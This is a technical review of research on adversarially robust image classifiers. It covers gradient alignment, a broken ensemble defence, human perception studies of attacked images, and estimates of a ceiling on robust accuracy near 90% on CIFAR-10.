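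Aggarwal and colleagues also found that small budgets were often more useful. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. The standard network scored 54.0%, the 1/255 network 76.0%, the 4/255 network 77.3% and the 8/255 network 69.3%. This fits the finding in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that alignment peaks at moderate robustness, although accuracy on a new kind of digit is only an indirect sign of alignment.

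The most recent evidence comes from privacy research. In a model inversion attack, the attacker has a classifier trained to recognize certain people and tries to recover their faces. The attacker starts with a face from an image generator and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust it until the classifier recognizes the target person. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran such attacks on face classifiers trained in 13 ways and plotted the gradients for two people at two stages of the attack. The more robust classifiers generally had more recognizable gradients, and the gradients of the adversarially trained classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

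How the gradients looked was a poor guide to what an attacker could extract. The gradients of one privacy defence, Trap-MID, were sparse and showed little of a face, yet the standard attack recovered the right person 40.1% of the time and a slightly modified attack did so 87.3% of the time. The gradients of another defence, NegLS, clearly traced a face, but the standard attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time and the modified one 69.2%. Smith and colleagues could predict an attacker's success much better from a classifier's accuracy with and without attacks than from a numerical score of gradient alignment.

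### Training for meaningful gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They needed networks that had learned meaningful gradients without any robust training, so they added a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_t is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is a direction that should make picture x look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient of f_t points in the same direction as g(x, t). The sum runs over all classes, so a picture of a dog also trains the gradients for cat, truck and the other classes. The weight λ sets how much the term counts. Training uses no attacked pictures.

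Nobody knows the correct direction g, and many different changes could make a dog look more like a cat. Ganz and colleagues tried four sources for g. Three set g to r − x, which points from the picture x towards a reference picture r for the target class. The reference was an arbitrary training picture from the class, the average of all its training pictures, or the picture nearest to x in a sample from the class.

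The fourth source was a diffusion model. The Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient is the difference between two log-density gradients, one for pictures of the target class and one for pictures of any class, and a diffusion model can estimate both. Ganz and colleagues used medium noise levels because the two gradients are almost identical at low noise and have little to do with the particular picture at high noise.

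They tested the networks with AutoAttack. The table shows a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Untouched pictures | l2 attack, ε = 0.5 | l∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to the nearest picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
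| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, l∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Raising λ made the attacked images look more like their target classes and also raised robust accuracy. The method did best where adversarial training does badly, such as on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. There, alignment to a diffusion model gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 28.30% for l∞ adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78% at 8/255.

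This is good evidence that training for alignment produces some robustness. It is weaker evidence that meaningfulness is the cause, because aligning to one arbitrary picture per class worked about as well as aligning to the class average. Suppose a network matched such a target exactly, with ∇f_t = c(r_t − x) for some constant c. Its score would then be

$$f_t(x) = -\tfrac{c}{2}\,\lVert x - r_t\rVert_2^2 + \text{const}$$

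A network like this compares each picture with one template per class. The difference between its dog and cat scores changes only when the picture moves along the line between the two templates, and small alterations can't easily move a picture far along that line. Real networks match the target only roughly, but some of the robustness may still come from training a simpler classifier. That would also help explain why ordinary accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points.

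Alignment also describes only the gradient's direction, but robustness depends on its length too. If m is the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival, and g is now the gradient of that gap, the nearest misclassified input lies at an l2 distance of roughly m/‖g‖₂.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ImageNet networks to have either small loss gradients or loss gradients aligned with image edges. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries averaged about 3,900 in a standard network and 37 in an adversarially trained network of the same design. Penalizing this sum, with no attacks in training, gave 51.58% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with about 56% for adversarial training. Training a network only to align its gradients with image edges, with no penalty on their size,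 gave 35.02% robust accuracy.

Direction alone raised a network's robustness from 0% to more than half that of adversarial training, a substantial effect on realistic pictures. The edge-trained network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, although its score gradients followed the edges more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56.

*Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Bansal and Kancharla, 2025) uses a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, to steer a network's gradients towards the structure of the image. A second term rewards stable predictions under random noise. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5, and 23% with an l∞ budget of 8/255.

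These figures almost equal those of Ganz and colleagues' diffusion-based method, but the second is far below the robust accuracy of the best current CIFAR-10 networks. The noise term may account for part of the gain, since stability under noise alone produces some robustness. The ImageNet results are preliminary. A ResNet-18 scored 48% at 4/255, against 43% for the baseline, but this was under a ten-step attack, which can overstate robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 35% under a ten-step attack and 23% under AutoAttack.

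### A defence with recognizable attacks and little robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their defence gives the network several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Separate classifiers then make predictions from the network's internal layers.

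The defence combines these classifiers by rescaling their scores and, for each class, taking a value such as the third highest instead of the average, so one fooled layer can't determine the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both at 8/255 and without adversarial training. Attacks that started from a blank image produced recognizable objects.

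Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10, in line with the results published with that code. But a plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes caused by the random noise, and the rule for combining layers also hid useful gradients. They therefore attacked a version that averages the layers and tested the resulting pictures on the real defence, which lowered robust accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Taking the better of this attack and one by a second team, robust accuracy was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test pictures each.

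An earlier version of this re-evaluation reported nearly zero robust accuracy because of a bug, which Fort (2025) identified in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's image rather than the original, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have moved by 160/255. With the correct budget, Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, but called this figure preliminary. The 11% and 14% above come from the corrected attack.

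Both sides therefore agree that some robustness remains, though the corrected figures are far below the original ones. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the successful attacks look meaningful, such as a change from cat to dog, while others don't. They also point to ME-Net, an older defence that also has interpretable attacks and low robustness.

A network can have meaningful gradients without being robust because the two properties are tested at different scales. An attack that draws an object from a blank picture takes many steps over a long distance and follows the broad slope of the loss, so small spikes hardly matter. Robust accuracy depends on whether the network misclassifies any picture within 8/255 of the original, and the same spikes can keep an attack from finding one. This weakens the argument, often made by researchers, that a robust network's gradients can't be hidden if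 attacks on it produce recognizable objects.

### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

The energy-based account relied on the fact that adding the same function c(x) to every class score leaves a network's probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding c(x) changes the gradient of each score by ∇c, which can be anything, while the loss, its gradient and the accuracy stay exactly the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a pretrained ImageNet network, whose altered version gives the same outputs but strongly distorted heatmaps.

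The same argument applies to robust networks. Adding the same function to every class score leaves a network's predictions unchanged on every image, so the network stays exactly as robust. But if the function's gradient looks like noise, the score gradients can become noisy too, even if they were meaningful before. It therefore matters which gradient researchers examine. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, which this change doesn't affect, whereas Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of a class score.

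The loss gradient is only somewhat harder to manipulate. Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave with tiny amplitude ε and high frequency m to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change each entry of the gradient by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, each entry can change by up to 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001.

These constructions show what is possible, but ordinary training has no reason to produce them. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that gradients look meaningful when the image model implicit in the class scores is a good one. To test this on CIFAR-100, they compared an ordinary network with one trained to improve that implicit model, one trained to worsen it, and one trained with a penalty on gradient size. They then generated pictures by following each network's score gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.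 The rate was 59.47% for the ordinary network, 72.75% for the improved one, 16.40% for the worsened one and 80.07% for the penalized one. Accuracy on real pictures varied much less, from 72.20% to 78.01%, so it is a poor indicator of how meaningful a network's gradients are.

### How researchers score alignment

Ganz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no quantitative measure of alignment existed, and judged it by looking at adversarially attacked images. Several numerical scores are now in use, and each measures something different.

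| Method | Used by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at gradients or heavily attacked pictures | Kaur and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues | No number, and the judges know what they hope to see |
| LPIPS distance to a diffusion model's gradient | *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* | Treats one direction as correct when many would do |
| Correlation with the picture's edges | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Counts edges in the background as well as the object's |
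| A second classifier's success in recognizing generated pictures | Srinivas and Fleuret | The second classifier may use patterns that people can't see |
| Overlap with the directions a face generator can follow | Smith and colleagues | Depends on the generator and on the attack |

The choice of gradient can reverse a comparison between networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the edge-trained network beat the adversarially trained one on class-score gradients but not on loss gradients, where its correlation with edges was 0.39, compared with 0.57 for the adversarially trained network.

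Using a second classifier to measure recognizability causes a similar problem, because the choice of classifier can change which network appears to yield the more recognizable faces. Smith and colleagues had two classifiers, one standard and one adversarially trained, identify the same reconstructed faces. The standard classifier identified 82.3% of the faces recovered from an unprotected network and 43.0% of those recovered from a strongly adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained classifier identified 46.3% and 90.1%, respectively.

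Human ratings could settle such disagreements, but the evidence from people is indirect. LPIPS has some support from human judgements of ordinary pictures. In a user study in *UniSlider* (2026), people saw a picture with two edited versions and chose the version that had changed more. The newer measures DreamSim and TPIPS matched their choices best, ahead of LPIPS. But gradients look unlike ordinary pictures, so this agreement may not carry over to them. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* and the edge study do not check their scores against people's ratings of gradients.

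*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) comes closer by using data on which parts of an object people rely on to recognize it. Networks trained to use the same parts were vulnerable mainly to attacks that people could detect and that altered those parts. This still measures only which parts of an image an attack alters, and finding out whether the attack changes what people see requires tests on human observers.

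A gradient can also look sensible without accurately describing the network. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests whether the pixels with the largest gradient entries matter most for the network's prediction, and finds that in standard networks they often don't.

### Is either property necessary or sufficient for the other?

No, neither property guarantees the other. Srinivas and Fleuret's added function shows that a network can be robust without meaningful score gradients, and the multi-scale defence shows that attacks can be recognizable even when robust accuracy is about 11%. In training, though, the two strongly tend to occur together. Every method described here that made networks robust also made their gradients more meaningful, and the methods that trained for meaningful gradients made networks more robust, though usually less so than adversarial training.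 Engineers can therefore use gradient alignment as an extra training goal, but not to certify a defence, which still has to withstand attacks designed specifically against it.

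## Do attacks on robust networks change what people see?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers inspecting their own attacked pictures. A better test is to show the pictures to people who know neither the original class nor the target, and record what they report. The first such tests used attacks on standard networks.

### Attacks on standard networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and perhaps a person. They put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail a viewer would miss. The attack could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 32/255 (an l∞ limit), which on a 224 by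 224 picture allows an l2 change of up to about 49. People can see changes this large, but with unlimited time they still generally recognize the original object.

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns that interrupts further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture as, for example, "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were untouched, and some carried an attack towards the other class. Others carried the same attack flipped upside down, so the change was equally large but no longer lined up with the picture.

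Most people made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the flipped controls. This was true of 22 of 35 people shown cats and dogs, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that errors rose by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points.

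The attack could cause extra mistakes just by degrading the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which neither available answer was correct, such as an airplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs, with a slightly larger budget of 40/255. In all three groups, people picked the attack's target more than half the time, so the attack also biased them towards that target. The bias was significant only in their quick answers.

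Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether the effect on people persisted with smaller changes and unlimited viewing time. They used l∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and showed two altered copies of one picture side by side, asking, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Because both copies came from the same original, people could not use its class to choose between them. About 390 people took part in each of three versions of the test. In the strictest version, one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the question alternated between the two classes, so a general preference for the cleaner picture could not produce the result.

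Averaged over all budgets, people in this version chose the picture that the networks favoured about 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. At 2/255 they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the attacks chose it 85.3% of the time. The bias is statistically reliable because many people took part, but it is tiny for any one person. When people classified single attacked pictures, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. Attacks on standard networks therefore carry a faint trace of the target class, which affects people's choices when they have no other basis for choosing.

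The way the question is asked strongly affects the results of such tests. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to a picture made to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to people making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, with only a short list of answers to choose from. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

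The choice of networks to attack also matters. Elsayed and colleagues found that a picture of a cat attacked towards "dog" looked markedly less like a dog when the attack targeted fewer networks. This fits Crawford and colleagues' distinction between patterns that many networks share and quirks of a single one, since attacking several networks at once should favour the shared patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks on convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, with attacks on self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People reliably judged the self-attention attacks to be more like the target class. These attacks made more changes along edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose changes had stronger edges.

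### Attacks on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo replaced the group of standard networks with one network at a time, which they called the guide. Their four guides were all ResNet-50s, trained with l2 budgets of 0 (a standard network), 1, 3 and 10. Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on attack budgets up to 30 because they estimated that random noise up to this size doesn't affect how people classify a picture.

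They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no noise pattern after it, and then buttons for the nine animal categories appeared in random positions. People had no time limit to answer. Each session included ten trials with a plain circle or triangle to estimate how often the person answered at random, and the results are corrected for this.

When the guide network was adversarially trained with a budget of 3 and the attack budget was 30, untargeted attacks led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of their answers. Targeted attacks led people to name the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Attacks on the standard guide network had almost no effect over the same range of attack budgets.

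Interpolation, which moves a picture in a straight line towards a real picture of the target class until it reaches the budget, also left people's answers at the baseline. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the line, and the second picture is only faintly visible in the resulting blend.

By comparison, the 2018 attacks could use an l2 change of up to 49, and people saw the images for a third as long, yet the attacks added only a few percentage points to the error rate. The tasks were different, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

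An attacker can calculate a network's gradient but not a person's, so a fair comparison uses pictures that were optimized against neither. Gaziv and colleagues trained a second network in the same way as the guide, from a different random start, and tested it on the guide's attacks. With robust networks, people needed a change about twice as large as the second network did to abandon the original category equally often. The gap was much larger with standard networks, where tiny attacks fooled the second network but barely affected people, so robust training closed most of it.

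### Which guide worked best, and how general was the effect?

The guide trained at 3 moved people most efficiently. People named its target at least 10% of the time once the attack budget reached 9, compared with 11 for the guide trained at 10. Interpolation and the guide trained at 1 did much worse, in that order, and the standard guide never reached 10%. (The published scores for interpolation and the guide trained at 1 are 47 and 196, which lie outside the range of 0 to 30 that the calculation covered, so only their rank is usable.)

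The off-manifold account predicts such a peak. An attack on a weakly trained guide probably uses much of its budget on patterns that people don't see, while an attack on a very strongly trained one must make larger and cruder changes to the image to alter the guide's answer. Gaziv and colleagues did not test this explanation. Three robust networks of one design are too few to identify the best training budget, and the difference between 9 and 11 is small.

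Guides trained with an l∞ budget had significantly less effect on what people saw than guides trained with an l2 budget. Limiting the attack itself by l∞ instead of l2 made little visible difference.

Gaziv and colleagues then changed the starting pictures, keeping the guide trained at 3 and the budget of 30.

| Starting picture | People named the target |
|---|---|
| Same image collection as the main test | 60% |
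| Same categories, different source | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The effect does not depend on starting from a picture of one of the nine animals. It also occurred, more weakly, with nine new target categories that the guide's classifier did not use. For these, the attack moved the guide's internal response towards its average response to 60 pictures of the new category.

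Untargeted attacks worked about equally well whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds, unlike the 2018 attacks, which depended on people being rushed. Some attacks aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and often produced single pictures that blended recognizable features of both. Aiming at three categories was much harder with the same limit on how much the picture could change.

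### Is a change of 30 small?

One could object that these changes are not small. The guide was trained to withstand changes of up to 3, and the attacks were ten times larger. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that replacing the object can turn a goldfinch into a pineapple with an l2 change of 19, and a hermit crab into a strawberry with a change of 22.

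A rough calculation shows why this is possible. The squared l2 norm adds up over pixels, so replacing a fraction f of a picture with part of another typically changes it by an l2 distance of about 130 × √f. A limit of 30 therefore allows an attack to replace about 5% of the picture. In a 224 by 224 picture, that is a square patch roughly 52 pixels wide, which is large enough to hold a small animal.

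That people ignore random noise of size 30 doesn't make the result much more surprising, because stability against noise is little evidence of stability against a well-chosen change. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to any given meaningful direction. A random change of length 30 typically moves the picture only about 0.08 along that direction, whereas an attack can move it the full 30.

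So it is unsurprising that some change of this size can alter what a picture shows. The main finding is that following a robust network's gradient produces such a change from most starting pictures, towards whichever category the experimenter chooses, without any human data. Pasting an object into a picture requires someone who knows what the object looks like and where it will fit. Interpolation uses no such knowledge and is a weak baseline, so the experiment does not show how the attacks compare with skilled editing.

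Robustness benchmarks on ImageNet usually use a budget of 4/255, which allows an l2 change of at most 6.1. Even the best guide needed an l2 change of 9 before people named its target 10% of the time. Most successful attacks within this budget are therefore unlikely to turn a picture into a recognizable example of the target class, at least by this method. A better guide might need less, and Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on human sensitivity.

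### A mistake, or a different picture?

All these experiments count an answer as an error when it differs from the original picture's label. This is an odd standard for judging people, because researchers normally decide what a picture shows by asking people. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by comparing hurried and unhurried viewing. People with enough time generally saw the original class in the attacked pictures, so the researchers concluded that hurried viewers had been fooled.

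By the same test, many of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures at a budget of 30 had really changed, because people did not return to the original category even with eight times as long to look. A network that changes its answer as people do is therefore not making a mistake on these pictures.

This reasoning justifies only some of the network's changes of answer. People typically need a change about twice as large as the second network does before they switch answers. Between those two sizes, the network has often switched when people have not, and those switches are real mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues study the reverse failure, in which networks keep their answer after people have changed theirs.

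The 90% and 60% figures also mix several outcomes, because people had to choose one of nine animals even when a picture was ruined, and could not answer "none of these" or "I can't tell". When the starting picture was random noise, people named the target 70% of the time, even though the resulting pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. A hint of the target is enough when a picture contains nothing else, but a photograph of a dog strongly suggests another answer. The 60% for ordinary starting pictures is therefore better evidence than the 70% for noise.

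The averages also don't show whether individual pictures were ambiguous. A rate of 60% could mean that some pictures clearly showed the target and others failed completely, or that viewers disagreed about the same picture. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from only two people per picture, too few to tell these cases apart.

### Do attacks change the parts people look at?

If a robust network recognizes a monkey the way people do, the easiest way to fool it should be to alter the monkey's face. *Adversarial Alignment* (2023) tests this on 283 networks, plus four adversarially trained ones. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it searches for the smallest l2 change that alters a network's classification. It then correlates that change with a map of the parts people find important for recognizing the object, such as faces on animals and wheels on cars.

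The attack needed larger changes to fool more accurate networks, but those changes overlapped less with the human maps. For the most accurate network, at 89.6% on ImageNet, the correlation between the changes and the maps was −0.15, compared with 0.38 for a network at 79.0%. The finding about size is less certain than the one about overlap, because the attack took only three steps and may have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

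The adversarially trained networks fell in between. They withstood large changes and their attacks overlapped moderately with the human maps, but those attacks altered the background at least as much as the object. The two experiments used different kinds of attack, which could explain why this looks at odds with Gaziv and colleagues' results. The smallest change that changes a network's answer can use any cue the network relies on, including the background, while an attack with a budget of 30 goes far past that point and can draw a new animal. The norm may also matter, because the robust networks in *Adversarial Alignment* had l∞ training, which produced the weaker guides in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment.

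Engineers can also train directly for overlap with the human maps. The neural harmonizer, tested in the same paper, adds a term to the loss that pushes a network's gradient-based map of important pixels towards the human one. Attacks on the harmonized networks overlapped more with the parts people use than attacks on any other network did. For example, an attack might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture alone. A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14 points more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but the smallest successful attacks on it were only about 60% as large as those on the adversarially trained network. Because the training uses human data on nearly 200,000 pictures, the results show that a network can learn to rely on the same parts as people, but not that robustness alone makes it do so.

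### Changes that help people

If a robust network's gradient adds features that people use, following it towards the correct class should make a picture easier to recognize. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a robust ResNet-50 and 16 kinds of animal. Each picture appeared for 17 milliseconds, so briefly that people classified only 75% of the unmodified ones correctly. They classified 84% correctly when the pictures had been changed to raise the network's score for the correct class, with an l2 budget of 20.

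Three ordinary ways of enhancing a picture, such as adjusting its contrast, did not help people significantly, although they changed the pictures more than the network-guided enhancement did. The gains from the network-guided enhancement were larger for difficult pictures. The network's score for the correct class was also better than earlier methods at predicting which pictures people would find difficult.

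Talbot and colleagues then used the enhanced pictures to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue. In most of these experiments the categories had random Greek names, so learners couldn't guess from the name. The enhancement began with an l2 budget of 8 and halved after each block of 16 pictures, until learners were seeing unaltered ones. Another version began with pictures the network rated easy. The full method, L-WISE, combined the two. The table gives learners' final accuracy on new, unaltered pictures, compared with 25% for guessing.

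| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier ones first, not enhanced | 49% | 44% |
| The same easier ones, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easier first (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

This is stronger evidence than a forced choice between labels on an altered picture. The test pictures were untouched, so learners must have picked up something from the enhanced pictures that also holds for real moths and lesions. Enhancement alone produced most of the gain, and also selecting easier pictures did not raise accuracy significantly further. But learners who had both enhancement and easier pictures finished training 20 to 23% faster than the control group.

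The changes can also mislead. Strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which sharpens the contrast with melanoma but hides how varied harmless moles are. The skin pictures came mostly from pale-skinned patients, so enhancement might teach learners an appearance of melanoma that doesn't carry over to darker skin.

### Pictures that divide people

An experimenter can stop at the boundary between two classes instead of pushing a picture all the way into the other class. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They steered a diffusion model towards digits that one classifier would label a 3 and another a 7, or that a single classifier would rate as equally likely to be either. The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting, whereas Gaziv and colleagues'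 method uses robust training to keep its images recognizable.

Of the 400 people who labelled the digits, 154 failed attention checks and were excluded, which left 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures. For about 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. For some of these, nearly everyone chose the same digit, so the picture was not on the boundary between the two digits as people see them. People were clearly divided on more than half of all the pictures.

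Wei and colleagues next trained the classifiers further on people's answers, and then on the answers of single participants. The individual classifiers predicted their participants' choices about 5 points better than the group classifier did. Using the classifiers for two participants, they could make digits that the two tended to read differently, more often than a random baseline would.

Searching near a classifier's decision boundary was a good way to find ambiguous digits, but before learning from people's answers, the classifiers could barely predict which of those digits people would disagree about. For one classifier, the correlation between its uncertainty about a picture and the degree to which people disagreed was 0.08 before this extra training and 0.74 afterwards.

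## Are the mistakes of the most robust networks really ambiguous images?

Wei and colleagues looked for ambiguous digits on purpose, but an attack in a robustness test can produce ambiguous images by accident. The network's answer is still marked wrong because the label stays the same. It isn't obvious how often this happens, since the standard attack budgets are well below the changes Gaziv and colleagues needed to alter what people see.

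An attacked picture that fools a network may still plainly show its original class, in which case the network has made a real mistake. The picture may instead have become too unclear for people to tell what it shows. Or it may now show a different class, and the network may be giving the answer people would give. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, call a picture invalid in either of the last two cases. They sorted the errors of the most robust CIFAR-10 network of the time and found that about 72% were real mistakes. Their study was small, but it is the best evidence available, and it suggests that most of the errors were not made on ambiguous images.

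### Sorting 2,629 errors

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million pictures, most of them made by image generators. It correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures when they were untouched and 73.71% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, which left 2,629 errors under attack.

Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 attacked pictures, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They also classified the originals. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

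Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one of the three people named it with high confidence, and as invalid otherwise. A single correct answer from an unsure person was not enough, because unsure people often named the right class, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

| What the attacked picture shows | Pictures | Share of the network's errors |
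|---|---|---|
| Its original class (a real mistake) | 1,902 | 72% |
| No clear class | about 443 | 17% |
| Another class | about 284 | 11% |

The last row covers the 39% of the 727 invalid pictures for which most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The published examples include a horse and a deer that had taken on features of a dog, and a cat that had taken on features of a bird. The original pictures looked nothing like the new class.

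The rule tends to count doubtful pictures as valid. If four raters guess at random among ten classes, at least two will pick the original label about 5% of the time. If they can tell that the picture shows an animal and guess among the six animal classes, that rises to 13%. A picture that two raters call a horse and two call a dog also counts as a valid horse. Based on the published averages, individual raters named the original class only about 83% of the time on valid pictures. So people could reasonably disagree about some of the 72%.

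However, robust accuracy also counts mistakes the network makes without an attack. A network that gets 93.68% of the original pictures right gets 632 wrong. Some of those were probably hard for people too. The three raters scored about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which puts their accuracy on the originals at roughly 85 to 89%. Some of the 727 may therefore have been unclear before the attack, as pictures of 32 by 32 pixels often are.

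The biggest weakness is the raters. There were only three, all from the research team, and they knew that every picture had fooled the network. The web page showed them their scores as they went, so they could learn from their mistakes. Strangers might do worse on these pictures, which would raise the share counted as invalid. The raters also couldn't answer "I can't tell", so low confidence has to stand in for it.

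### How well would people do?

On average, the three people named the original class for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right, since the network did. This gives

$$\frac{7371 + 0.637 \times 2629}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

GPT-4 got 44.12% of the 2,629 right, which by the same sum gives 85.31%.

The 90.46% is people's accuracy on images optimized to fool the network by following its gradient, so it is not a human robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues say that it does not show how people would do if the attack were aimed at them. Nobody can compute a person's gradient, so that score remains unknown, and it could be much lower. The figure also depends on the network, because an attack on a different network would produce different images.

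People lost about 9.5 points on these pictures, while the network lost 26.3. By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the network's loss is due to the network itself, since ordinary viewers avoided that much of it without ever training on attacked pictures.

To give a fairer score, Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test. The network classified 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 correctly, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Both scores went up by about six points, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

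The new score also favors the network, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid pictures only among its errors. AutoAttack altered the other 7,371 pictures too, and if any of those stopped looking like their original class, the network's unchanged answer still counts as correct. A fairer test would check a sample of both groups for invalid pictures. It would also have to repeat the check for every new network, since the pictures spoiled by an attack on one network are a poor guide to which ones an attack on the next will spoil.

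### The plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had a second reason to think that robust accuracy has a ceiling. They trained more than 200 networks of various sizes on various amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated pictures of perfect quality it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but E stays. The fit gave E = 0.48. Among the trained networks, accuracy under attack was close to 1.26 − 0.75 × L, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

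This is close to the 90.46% for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues took the match as support for both numbers. The match is weaker than it looks, because the conversion from loss to accuracy comes from networks with higher losses and has to be extrapolated. The team also fitted a second formula, which handles poor training pictures better and gives E = 0.52. With the same conversion, that puts the ceiling at about 87%. The formula also doesn't explain why a floor exists. Invalid pictures are one possible cause, but a limit of the network design or the training method would produce the same pattern.

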